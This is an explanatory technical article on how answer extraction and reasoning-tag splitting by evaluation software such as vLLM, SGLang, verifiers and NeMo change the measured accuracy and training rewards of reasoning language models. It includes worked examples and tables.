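# How output parsing changes the measured accuracy and training rewards of reasoning language models

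## How a completion becomes a score

A reasoning language model writes out its reasoning at length before it gives an answer. Developers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually publish the result as one percentage. A program looks for the answer in each text the model writes and compares it with the known answer. Looking for the answer is called output parsing, and the code that does it is the parser. If the parser extracts the wrong text or finds nothing, the program marks a correct solution wrong and the percentage drops, even though the model has not changed. Developers also use such programs to give rewards in training, where a parsing error can change the model itself.

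The rule used to extract an answer can change measured accuracy substantially. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and scored the same outputs under three rules. Taking the last number in each output gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for a closing equals sign, gave 54.59% because in some outputs it picked up a number from the middle of the working. This is one model on one benchmark, and a gap of 36 points is probably unusual. But the outputs were limited to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Reasoning models can write tens of thousands, which gives a loose rule many more wrong numbers to match.

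### One completion, step by step

Suppose a theatre has 40 rows of 35 seats, and on Friday 150 seats stayed empty. How many seats did the audience fill? Here is an invented reply, with the tags described in words:

> *(tag that opens the reasoning)* 40 × 35 = 1,200, and 1,200 − 150 = 1,050, so the answer is 1,050. Wait, 40 × 35 is 1,400, not 1,200. Then 1,400 − 150 = 1,250. *(tag that closes the reasoning)* On Friday the audience filled `\boxed{1,250}` of the 1,400 seats.

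Everything the model generated here is the completion. The text between the tags is the reasoning segment, and the text after them, meant for the user, is the answer segment. The tags are delimiters. The box is a typesetting command that evaluators borrowed because a program can easily search for it.

The model first generates text until it emits a stop signal or reaches a length limit. The parser then splits the completion at the closing tag and sets the reasoning aside, though models differ in how they mark that boundary. Next it applies an extraction rule to the answer segment. Here the rule is to take the content of the last box, which gives "1,250". Normalisation puts this string in a standard form, in this case by deleting the comma, which leaves "1250". A verifier, the program or model that checks whether two answers match, compares the result with the benchmark's reference answer,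 also "1250", and records a 1. A mismatch would give a 0. The benchmark score is the average of these ones and zeros.

Small changes to the code spoil the result:

| What the parser does | String it compares with "1250" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the last box in the answer segment, deletes the comma | 1250 | correct |
| Does not split; takes the number after the first "the answer is" | 1050 | wrong |
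| Takes the last number in the answer segment | 1400 | wrong |
| Takes the last box, leaves the comma in | 1,250 | wrong |

The model solved the problem in all four rows.

Real evaluation software follows the same order. The documentation page lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* describes a widely used open-source program that passes raw responses through optional "filters", such as a search pattern or the removal of blank space, before a scorer compares them with the reference and combines the results. A companion page, lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics*, shows that each test's writer makes many of the scoring choices. The exact-match comparison can ignore capitals, punctuation and chosen patterns, and the page's example removes commas and dollar signs, so whether "1,250" equals "1250" depends on a few lines in a configuration file. If a test has no filter, the scorer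 compares the raw text unchanged. When a model answers each question several times, the default setting scores only the first attempt.

The research protocol in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) also scores the last boxed answer. Its matching step allows for angle units, percentages, ordinals and matrices. On whole-number problems, it accepts an equivalent fraction or decimal but rejects a response that doesn't choose between several answers. A completion that yields no answer counts as wrong, while a crash that left no saved response counts as missing data. This distinction determines which completions stay in the denominator when accuracy is calculated.

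### Why reasoning models are harder to score than a multiple-choice test

Multiple-choice tests offer a way round most of this. The evaluator need not ask the model to write anything. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions with three options each, takes this route for open-weight models: it computes the probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question. If an option y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and x is the question, then the option's log-likelihood is

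L(y | x) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The option with the highest probability under the model counts as its answer, usually after an adjustment for length so that short options don't win just because they are short. This method doesn't extract an answer from generated text, so it avoids extraction errors. A variant that needs less compute compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply.

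This method cannot score closed models, because their developers do not expose the necessary probabilities, so CompMath-MCQ had to score those models from generated text. The first-token variant also depends on how the model begins its reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is a valid option letter but not the answer the reply gives. This dependence can lower scores sharply. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge exam with four options per question, Verma measured the same model at between 75.2% and 77.2% with three workable set-ups. First-letter scoring behind a chat template, the fixed wrapping that marks the turns of a conversation, gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

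Reading a reasoning model's option probabilities straight after the question measures a much weaker system, because the model has not yet done the reasoning its answer depends on. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut the reasoning of five open-weight models at every tenth of its length, forced an immediate answer and recorded the option probabilities. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 30.8% to 42.3% with no reasoning and from 49.0% to 73.1% with all of it. Reading the probabilities after the reasoning is better, but formatting can still distort them. Qwen3-8B put box formatting into 27% of its traces, which biased the probabilities towards the letter A and lowered the model's accuracy over the last tenth of the reasoning.

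The usual method is to let the model write and then search its text for the answer. The search can easily pick the wrong value from a reasoning model's text, which contains candidate answers, abandoned values and corrections. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning models, shows a trace where the model breaks off an algebra solution with "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

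Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, collected traces from three open-weight 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. They marked each answer proposal, meaning a sentence in which the model arrived at an answer and could plausibly have stopped. Traces averaged 5.7 to 10.2 proposals, depending on the model. At least half of the mid-trace proposals were followed by a word like "Wait" or "But". In 84–89% of traces, all the proposals gave the same value, so a parser that matched text in the reasoning would often return the same answer anyway. The other 11–16% contained at least two different answers. If anything, these counts underestimate how much text a careless rule could match, because they leave out hedged guesses and intermediate arithmetic and cover only traces that reached a final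 answer.

### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a correct answer that the scorer marks wrong, like the "1,250" with its comma. A false positive is a wrong or missing answer that the scorer marks correct. This can happen under a last-number rule when the last number in a failed solution equals the reference answer by chance.

Let A be the model's true accuracy, f₋ the share of its correct answers that the scorer rejects, and f₊ the share of its wrong or missing answers that the scorer accepts. Then

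measured accuracy = A(1 − f₋) + (1 − A)f₊

Suppose a model's true accuracy is A = 0.80, and the scorer rejects 10% of its correct answers (f₋ = 0.10) and accepts 2% of its wrong ones (f₊ = 0.02). On 1,000 questions, the scorer credits 720 of the model's 800 correct answers and 4 of its 200 wrong ones, so the published accuracy is 72.4% instead of 80%.

Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the formula for A. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 were estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to work out whether a score will be too high or too low. Subtracting A from the formula leaves an error of (1 − A)f₊ − A·f₋, which is zero when A = f₊ / (f₊ + f₋). With the rates above, that is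 about 17%. A model with lower true accuracy than that scores too high, and a model with higher true accuracy scores too low. The paper's example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so the error is zero at a true accuracy of 75%.

Parsing errors also shrink the differences between models. If two models share the same error rates, the formula multiplies the true gap between them by 1 − f₋ − f₊, here 0.88, so a real lead of 10 points becomes a measured lead of 8.8. This is tolerable because the models keep their order, but when the rates differ, the order can change. Suppose a second model has a true accuracy of only 76% but formats its answers more tidily, so its f₋ is 2% instead of 10%. It scores 75.0% and ranks above the better model.

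Such rates are realistic for mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. It also cites averages that imply f₋ between 7% and 14% on mathematics but between 42% and 65% on general science questions, where a correct answer can take many more forms. An error rate measured on one benchmark therefore may not apply to another.

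The scoring method can also reverse how models rank. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) compared pattern-based scoring with labels from a judge model across 36 models and 15 tasks. Human annotators agreed with the judge 97.5% of the time on a sample. On multiple-choice tasks, pattern-based scoring lowered Qwen-3 32B by almost 18 places in the ranking and raised the far smaller Gemma-3 4B by 6.

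### Solving the problem, stating the answer, and getting the layout right

To earn a 1, a model has to solve the problem and state the answer in a layout that the parser can read. A model may work out 1,250 but end its completion without stating it. Or it may write "Answer: 1,250" when the parser accepts only a boxed answer. The second case is a format failure, meaning that the layout of the completion prevents the parser from reading its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Both cases score 0, the same as an arithmetic error.

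In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), the untrained version of Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200. Spot checks found step-by-step reasoning that reached correct answers, but the model did not reliably finish with the required answer line. The paper therefore treats the zero as a baseline for format compliance, not reasoning. Any later training that teaches the model to write the answer line will look like a large gain in skill. The missing line cannot explain every zero, however, because the line-based extractor covered only 167 of the 200 tasks.

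Strong models also lose points this way. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest of linguistics puzzles, compares answers with the key by position, so one missing line can give a whole row of otherwise correct items a score of zero. Light repair of the output, such as removing item labels the model had copied, raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 and that of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. Scores did not change for runs that were already clean.

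Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues separate the loss from parsing from the loss from matching because the two need different repairs. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points on open-ended mathematics, 29.0 of them because the parser could not find the "Final answer" phrase that the prompt had requested. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple choice, but only 0.5 of them came from parsing. The rest were lost when matching rejected answers that the parser had found. The parse rate, meaning the share of completions from which the parser obtains an answer, was high and would not have revealed this loss.

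It is fair to test layout when a program will consume the output, because a script that reads a field from a file can fail if the format is wrong. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), a study of models in environmental life-cycle assessment, points out that deviations a human reader barely notices can matter a good deal inside data-processing software. Some tests make layout the whole task. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of how it trained a family of open models, includes one such benchmark, IFEval. It consists of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, so a response that fails the format fails the test.

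Penalising a missing box is unfair when the claim is not about formatting. If a developer reports that one model is better at mathematics than another, a missing box is not evidence for or against that claim. Where both skills matter, the developer can report a separate score for each. It is also unfair to penalise a model for a layout that the evaluator requested. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the prompt asked for a source marker after each answer, and the parser kept the marker as part of the answer. The strict score was 154 out of 400 without a misleading hint and 0 out of 400 with one, but the hint had changed only how often the model added the marker. Once the researchers deleted the marker, all 800 responses were correct.

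### The same score as a training reward

The ones and zeros can also train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs receive rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. *Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the case where an automatic check of the answer determines the reward. A completion receives a fixed reward (10 in Tulu 3) if the check finds its answer correct, and 0 otherwise. For GSM8K problems, the check extracted the final number, and for competition mathematics it used the same extraction logic as the evaluation. *DeepSeek-R1* asked for mathematical answers in a set form, such as inside a box, so that a rule could check them, and added an equally weighted format reward for placing the reasoning between tags. It trained with GRPO, which scores several completions of the same prompt and reinforces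 those that score above the group's average.

The parser is therefore part of the reward. A correct solution scores zero if the parser can't read its answer, just as a wrong one does, and training makes the model less likely to produce either whenever other attempts at the same question scored higher. A false positive instead rewards a mistake. As Gupta and Joshi put it, reinforcement learning optimises for what the verifier rewards rather than what its designer intended, so the verifier's errors become part of the model's behaviour.

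## Separating the reasoning from the answer

Before a parser can look for an answer, a program has to determine where the reasoning ends. This was easy in the theatre example because the completion had an opening tag, a closing tag and an answer after it. Many real completions lack one of these, and widely used programs handle such completions differently. Given the same text, one program may pass on only the answer, another may pass on all the reasoning followed by the answer, and another may pass on nothing.

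### Where the tags come from

A model writes tags because its developer trained it to, for instance with a format reward like DeepSeek's, and developers have not agreed on one pair. According to SGLang's *Reasoning Parser*, the documentation of an open-source program that runs models on a server, DeepSeek's and Qwen's models share a pair of tags built on the word "think". Kimi K2 Thinking puts the same word between small triangles, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss opens a separate "analysis" channel. IBM's Granite models use the plain English phrases "Here's my thought process:" and "Here's my response:", according to NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, the guide to a similar program. A parser set up for one model family will often find no delimiter in the output of another.

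The model does not always write the opening tag. If the chat template ends the prompt with that tag, the model writes only the closing one. Qwen does this with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 to make sure the model reasons, and notes in the model card that output with only a closing tag is normal. The original DeepSeek-R1 also leaves out the opening tag, according to SGLang, while the later R1-0528 writes both.

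Templates can also switch reasoning off. To do this, the Qwen3 template puts an empty pair of reasoning tags into the prompt, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*. The model continues as if it had already finished reasoning, and its completion normally contains no tags.

An evaluator could edit the template so that the model writes both tags again, but this may also affect whether the model reasons. In *When will you fix the model replies missing‹/think›\n start tags*, a thread on a model's discussion page, xldistance complained that a chat interface could no longer collapse the reasoning. Someone suggested deleting the opening tag from the template, but warned that the model may then skip its reasoning on some questions. Scores before and after such an edit would not be comparable.

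A completion may contain no reasoning tags for several reasons. The user may have switched reasoning off, or the model may have skipped it. The template may have supplied the opening tag, and the model may have hit the length limit before writing the closing one. Another program may also have already removed the reasoning. The text alone often doesn't show which of these happened, so every parser has to guess or get the information from somewhere else.

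### When two programs remove the reasoning, or neither does

Either the server or the evaluation code can separate the reasoning from the answer. Someone who starts a server with SGLang or vLLM, another open-source serving program, can name a reasoning parser for the model. The server then returns the reasoning in one field and the answer in another, `content`, which benchmarks usually score. In SGLang, the separation is on by default once the operator has named a parser, but any single request can switch it off, so two people who query the same server may score different texts. In *reasoning outputs*, vLLM's developers encourage users to switch from the `reasoning_content` field to `reasoning` in case they remove the older name. If they do, code that rebuilds the full completion from the old field would lose the reasoning.

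Without a reasoning parser on the server, the content field holds everything the model wrote, including its reasoning. Most benchmarks expect only the final answer in that field, according to NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*. NVIDIA's evaluation software, NeMo Evaluator, can therefore remove the reasoning with an "interceptor", a step between the server and the benchmark.

Some libraries include their own parsers, such as verifiers, which the company Prime Intellect publishes for building tasks that train or test language models. Its *ThinkParser* uses strict splitting, returning the text after the last closing tag, or an empty string if it finds no closing tag. Its *MaybeThinkParser* uses permissive splitting, making the same cut but returning the whole text if it finds no closing tag. The documentation gives no version number for either parser, and the library changes quickly.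 Brown (2026), in *verifiers 0.4.1*, dates that release to 3 November 2026 and lists dozens of development versions from the three weeks after it.

If the server has already removed the reasoning, the strict parser receives an answer without a closing tag and returns an empty string, so every completion fails, including the correct ones. The guidance in verifiers is not to use ThinkParser with Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1 for this reason, which it attributes to the models parsing their tags automatically. That advice is safe, but the cause is the server's configuration, not the model. Qwen's thinking models do write a closing tag, and it reaches the evaluation code unless something on the server removes it.

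The permissive parser survives the same mistake, because it leaves a text without a closing tag as it is. Running it twice gives the same result as running it once. Its weakness is unfinished reasoning, as the combinations show:

| What arrives from the server | Strict parser passes on | Permissive parser passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text, reasoning finished | the answer | the answer |
| Raw text, reasoning unfinished | nothing | the unfinished reasoning |
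| Reasoning already removed, answer present | nothing | the answer |
| Reasoning already removed, no answer reached | nothing | nothing |

The strict parser suits raw text, and the permissive one suits text that the server has already split. The last row applies to servers that send an empty content field when the model never finishes reasoning. Not every server does this. NVIDIA notes that some benchmarks raise an error if that field is empty.

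If neither program removes the reasoning, the extraction rule searches the whole completion, and the result depends on the rule. In the theatre example, the first-match rule failed on the unsplit text, but a last-box rule would not have. This error is harder to notice than double removal because the score falls by a few points or not at all, whereas double removal would have produced a column of zeros.

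### What real parsers do with missing tags

A parser that requires an opening tag in the output fails on models whose template puts that tag in the prompt. NVIDIA's Dynamo handles this with "force-reasoning" parsers, which treat the output as reasoning from the first token. Its other parsers require an opening tag. The parsers for DeepSeek-R1, Mistral and several Nemotron models force reasoning, but the `qwen3` parser does not. NVIDIA's guide nevertheless recommends `qwen3` for Qwen3.5, whose template puts the opening tag in the prompt, and shows a correctly separated reply. Dynamo presumably recovers the tag at some other step, but the guide doesn't explain how, so operators may want to check the separation with a real request.

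SGLang gets the same effect without the name, since its `deepseek-r1` parser accepts output both with and without the opening tag. vLLM builds the assumption into a base class, shared code from which vLLM derives its DeepSeek-R1 parser. In undated documentation, vLLM gives the code of this base class, which works in three steps:

1. If the completion contains an opening tag, discard the tag and everything before it.
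2. If the remaining text has no closing tag, treat all of it as reasoning and return no content.
3. Otherwise, split at the first closing tag and return what follows as content.

The description in NVIDIA's *core.tokenizers.text.parsers.deepseek_r1_reasoning_parser* matches these steps for a parser in Megatron, NVIDIA's training software.

These steps apply when the server sends a finished reply. When it streams the reply, vLLM's base class runs different code, which labels text as content until an opening tag appears. If the template supplies that tag, the same completion would count as reasoning when sent whole and as answer when streamed. Parsers for particular models can override this, and the newer Qwen3 parser does.

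The Qwen3 parser also shows how a software update can change a score. In vLLM versions 0.11.1 and 0.13.0, the *qwen3 reasoning parser* required both the opening and closing tags, and if either was missing, it returned the entire text as content. By version 0.18.0, if the closing tag was missing, the parser treated all the text as reasoning and returned no content, on the assumption that the model had run out of room. If a request explicitly switches reasoning off, however, text without a closing tag still counts as content. Version 0.20.1 keeps these rules and also ends the reasoning at a tool call, because Qwen3.5 sometimes calls a tool without closing its reasoning first.

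According to a comment in the newer code, the reversal is due to Qwen3.5, whose template supplies the opening tag, whereas older models, up to the "2507" release, write the tag themselves. But Qwen's card for Thinking-2507 describes a template that already supplied the opening tag. The parser in version 0.11.1 would therefore have left even a finished completion from that model unsplit, with the reasoning, closing tag and answer all in the content field. A user could easily have chosen this parser by mistake, because SGLang recommends a parser called `qwen3` for the model and vLLM listed one of the same name for the "Qwen3 series". NVIDIA's example for a related model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, instead uses vLLM's `deepseek_r1` parser, which needs only the closing tag.

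The newer vLLM parser checks the reasoning setting in the request, which resolves some of the ambiguous cases but not all. NVIDIA warns that Kimi K2.7 may keep reasoning after a request has switched reasoning off. A parser that relies on the setting would then return unfinished reasoning as an answer.

NVIDIA's interceptor for evaluations takes the permissive approach. The code in *Source code for nemo_eval.adapters.interceptors.reasoning_interceptor* (2025) uses a single substitution to delete everything up to and including the last closing tag. If the completion has no closing tag, the code deletes nothing. A comment above the substitution mentions a missing opening tag, but the code has no branch for a missing closing tag.

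The table below applies these rules to eight completions, with OPEN and CLOSE standing for the opening and closing tags. The vLLM columns assume a non-streamed reply with reasoning enabled and no tool calls. The table ignores differences in whitespace.

| Completion | ThinkParser | MaybeThinkParser; NeMo interceptor (2025) | vLLM base class; vLLM 0.20.1 for Qwen3 | vLLM 0.11.1 for Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
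| Both tags: OPEN work CLOSE answer | answer | answer | answer | answer |
| Closing tag only: work CLOSE answer | answer | answer | answer | work CLOSE answer |
| Opening tag only: OPEN work | nothing | OPEN work | nothing | OPEN work |
| No tags: text | nothing | text | nothing | text |
| Nothing after the closing tag: OPEN work CLOSE | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Two blocks: OPEN work CLOSE remark OPEN more work CLOSE answer | answer | answer | remark OPEN more work CLOSE answer | remark OPEN more work CLOSE answer |
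| Answer quotes a closing tag: OPEN work CLOSE part 1 CLOSE part 2 | part 2 | part 2 | part 1 CLOSE part 2 | part 1 CLOSE part 2 |
| Answer quotes an opening tag, and the prompt supplied the real one: work CLOSE part 1 OPEN part 2 | part 1 OPEN part 2 | part 1 OPEN part 2 | nothing | part 2 |

Only the first and fifth rows have the same result in every column. In the fifth, the model states its answer only inside the reasoning, so a parser that scores the answer segment finds no answer there, whichever splitting rule it uses.

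Splitting at the last closing tag works when the output has two reasoning blocks, but if the answer quotes a closing tag, it loses everything in the answer before that tag. Splitting at the first closing tag keeps that answer whole but leaves the second reasoning block in the two-block case. In the last row, the error comes from an opening tag. vLLM's code first discards everything up to the first opening tag it finds, which here is a quotation inside the answer, so the real closing tag is discarded along with the reasoning. This step also changes the two-block case. If the prompt supplied the first opening tag, vLLM's base class finds only the second one, discards the first block and returns the answer alone. Models will rarely quote a tag when solving mathematics problems, but they might when answering questions about programming with language models.

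ThinkParser also has a format-reward check that is stricter than the parser. The check requires the completion to start with an opening tag. When that tag is in the prompt instead, the completion parses correctly but fails the check, which affects the reward if the check is used in training.

### One unfinished completion under two parsers

A model solving an algebra problem whose reference answer is 17 may reach a value, start to recheck it, and then hit the length limit. Its completion ends with "so x = 17, but wait".

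A completion might end without a closing tag just as the model is about to reconsider a result of 17, which matches the reference answer. ThinkParser returns an empty string, so the extraction rule finds nothing and the completion scores 0. MaybeThinkParser returns the entire text. If the extraction rule takes the last number, it finds 17 and the completion scores 1, even though the model never gave 17 as its answer. If the reference were 19, the completion would score 0 with either parser, so MaybeThinkParser can raise the score in such cases but never lower it.

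The permissive result also depends on the next step. There is no box here, so a rule that accepts only boxed answers would return nothing unless it had a fallback. The documentation for both parsers in the verifiers library includes a sample function for boxed answers that falls back to returning the text it received. An exact comparison with "17" would reject that long string, but a more lenient check that searched it for a matching number might accept it.

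Suppose 80 of a benchmark's 1,000 completions are unfinished, and in 20 of these the last number happens to equal the reference. The permissive parser then gives an accuracy 2 percentage points higher than the strict one on the same completions. A model that reasons at greater length hits the limit more often, so the permissive parser raises its score more, which can distort a comparison between two models. Evaluators should decide explicitly whether an unfinished completion counts as wrong or as something else, rather than let the choice of parser determine it.

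Upgrading the server can have the same effect as changing the parser. Under vLLM 0.11.1, the Qwen3 parser would return "so x = 17, but wait" and everything before it as content, while under 0.20.1 it would return no content. If a team evaluated an old model before the upgrade and a new one after it, part of the measured difference would come from the server.

Evaluators can look for unfinished reasoning in their logs. The interceptor described in NVIDIA's *Reasoning* counts the responses in which reasoning started and those in which it finished, meaning that the software found the closing tag. In a sample log from NVIDIA, 2,860 of 3,672 responses contained reasoning and all 2,860 finished, so NVIDIA concludes that the length limit was high enough. That conclusion follows for responses with a visible opening tag. But if the template supplies the opening tag, an unfinished completion contains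 no tags and is indistinguishable from a response without reasoning in a count based on tags. Reading a few of the other 812 responses would help to check the conclusion.

### When the evaluator writes the closing tag

All these rules treat the closing tag as the end of the reasoning, but the model does not always write the tag itself. To save computation, developers sometimes stop the reasoning early or at a fixed budget, insert the closing tag and let the model continue with its answer. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the South Korean institute KAIST, tested whether models stop reasoning once the tag is inserted.

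The researchers used four open-weight models: Qwen3-14B, QwQ-32B, and two models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, and the competition problems from AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The researchers used two existing methods to choose where to stop the reasoning. DEER tries out an answer when the model writes "Wait" and stops if the model is confident enough in it. DynaSoR prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops once the answers agree. The researchers inserted a closing tag at the chosen point and counted how often the model later wrote another one.

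| Model | Second closing tag with DEER, average of five benchmarks | With DynaSoR | Highest rate on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

The highest figure comes from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, so it represents 23 completions. The two 14-billion-parameter models differ too much for size to be the whole explanation, and the researchers suspect that training also matters. Without early stopping, the average rate was 0.0% for all four models. Evaluators can probably ignore the problem unless they enforce a reasoning budget. The risk grows with the amount of reasoning removed. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, second tags were rare when DEER removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of completions when it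 removed more than nine-tenths.

The text before the second tag reads like more reasoning. In the affected AIME completions of R1-Distill-14B under DEER, the model wrote a median of 4,674 tokens between the inserted tag and the last tag it wrote itself, and a median of 463 tokens after that. The first stretch contained a median of 22 "Wait"s and the second a median of zero. Across the five benchmarks, the first stretch tended to be longer when DEER had cut off more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67 over 168 completions). The model seems to be doing the reasoning that the early stop prevented, though Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this is an inference from its behaviour.

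Further experiments support this interpretation. The researchers increased R1-Distill-14B's attention to the inserted tag while the model wrote its answer. Under DEER, the rate of second tags fell from 16.3% to 3.8% and the average answer segment shrank from 1,252 to 667 tokens, while accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3% to 75.1%. For the completions that had continued reasoning, however, accuracy often fell, for example from 91.9% to 79.8% on MATH-500, because the extra reasoning had been helping. The researchers also tried preventing the model from writing a second closing tag, but answer segments grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4%. A completion with a single, well-placed closing tag can therefore still have thousands of tokens of reasoning after it, so counting tags will miss some completions that continue reasoning.

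The text that a parser extracts from such a completion depends on whether its input includes the inserted tag. If it does, a parser that splits at the first closing tag passes on all the renewed reasoning, while one that splits at the last passes on only the text after the model's own tag. If the evaluation code sends the inserted tag as part of the prompt and parses only the continuation, a model that stopped reasoning as intended produces no closing tag, and the strict parser rejects its answer.

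Koh and colleagues scored the last box, which is the safer choice here because the model often wrote one box just before its second closing tag and another at the end. A rule that takes the first box could return a value the model later revised. A completion can also hit the length limit between the two closing tags. Even a strict parser accepts such a completion, because it has a closing tag in the right place, but the text the parser passes on may stop mid-reasoning, as in "so x = 17, but wait". Koh and colleagues did not measure how many of these completions a scorer would misjudge. An evaluator who inserts closing tags can at least record where, so that readers can tell them from the model's own.

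## Choosing the rule that finds the answer

Once the reasoning has been removed, the parser has to pick one short string from the remaining text. Most parsers use regular expressions, a notation for text patterns in which `[A-D]`, for example, matches any one capital letter from A to D. Models phrase answers in more ways than the author of a pattern can foresee, so every rule fails on some outputs. The examples below are invented, and the patterns are simplified.

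| Rule | What it looks for | An output that defeats it | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase | `The answer is ...` | Answer: C | nothing |
| Required field | `"answer": "[A-D]"` | "answer": "Paris" | nothing |
| Last box | the last `\boxed{...}` | The roots are `\boxed{3}` and `\boxed{5}`. | 5 |
| Last option letter | the last `[A-D]` standing alone | The answer is B. Vitamin C plays no part. | C |
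| Last number | the last run of digits | They pay 18 dollars for 3 tickets. | 3 |
| Match anywhere | the reference answer, here 17, anywhere in the text | It can't be 17, so it must be 19. | 17, scored as correct |
| Cascade | a box; failing that, "the answer is"; failing that, the last number | `\boxed{12}`. Wait, I missed two cases, so the answer is 14. | 12 |

The phrase and field rules find nothing here, which at least lowers the parse rate, but the other rules return a plausible wrong value, so the parse rate stays high.

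Small details of a pattern can also change the extracted answer. A box pattern that stops at the first closing brace extracts `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. The number pattern in *EffGen* (2026), a framework for running small models as agents, is `\d+(\.\d+)?`. It doesn't match a minus sign, so on its own it extracts 5 from −5.

### First match or last match

A pattern often matches in several places, and the parser has to choose one. In the theatre example, the model wrote "the answer is 1,050" and then corrected itself to 1,250. A first-match rule returns the abandoned value, while a last-match rule may return the correction. Cheng and colleagues found conflicting answers in more than a tenth of their traces, so the choice matters if the rule searches the reasoning. Splitting at the closing tag removes most, but not all, of this risk because some models keep reasoning after the tag.

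Last-match rules fail when the model answers first and explains afterwards. In the reply "The answer is B. If you forget to halve the base, you might think the answer is D," the last match is D, but the model's answer is B, the first match. Reasoning models usually put their conclusion at the end, so the last match is the better default for them. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) follows this rule and takes the last closing phrase in the test's language. *EffGen* takes the first option letter, but only within the final answer, where a second letter is more likely to be a comment than a correction.

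Some rules extract the wrong answer from replies to questions of the form "Which of these is NOT correct?" Suppose a model replies "A is correct. B is correct. D is correct. That leaves C." A rule that searches for "... is correct" returns A if it takes the first match and D if it takes the last, but the model's answer was C. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure in rules built to find the "correct" option, but doesn't count how often it happens. A rule that searches for the word "answer" avoids this error.

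### Trying several rules in turn

Many evaluators use a cascade, which tries a strict rule first and looser ones only if that finds nothing. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) gives the usual reason, that models sometimes produce the correct answer without following the requested format. For GSM8K and the AIME 2025 competition problems, its parser takes the first number in the last box. If there is no box, it takes the last number in the final 160 characters. The short window keeps the fallback from taking a number from much earlier in the working.

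The rules that find the answers in a cascade differ greatly between models. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, sampled 64 answers to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems from several models and, for three of the models, recorded which rule extracted each answer. The prompt asked for the final number after the marker `####`. The last column below shows the score that a marker-only parser would have produced, calculated as the share of answers with the marker times the accuracy of those answers.

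| Model | Marker | Box | "The answer is" | Last number | Accuracy, full cascade | Accuracy, marker only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B | 99.9% | <0.1% | – | <0.1% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9% | 14.7% | – | 0.4% | 90.6% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | <0.1% | 22.0% | 76.3% | 78.0% | 1.2% |

Qwen leads Tülu by 4.5 points with the cascade. Using the marker alone would instead put Tülu 9 points ahead and make Llama appear unable to do school arithmetic. These are chat models, not reasoning models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that difference.

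In their main runs on the MATH competition problems, Qian and He counted any answer without a box as wrong instead of using such a cascade. Llama left out the box in 27.7% of its answers and scored 47.0%. If the comparison step made no mistakes, Llama's true accuracy was between 47.0% and 74.7%.

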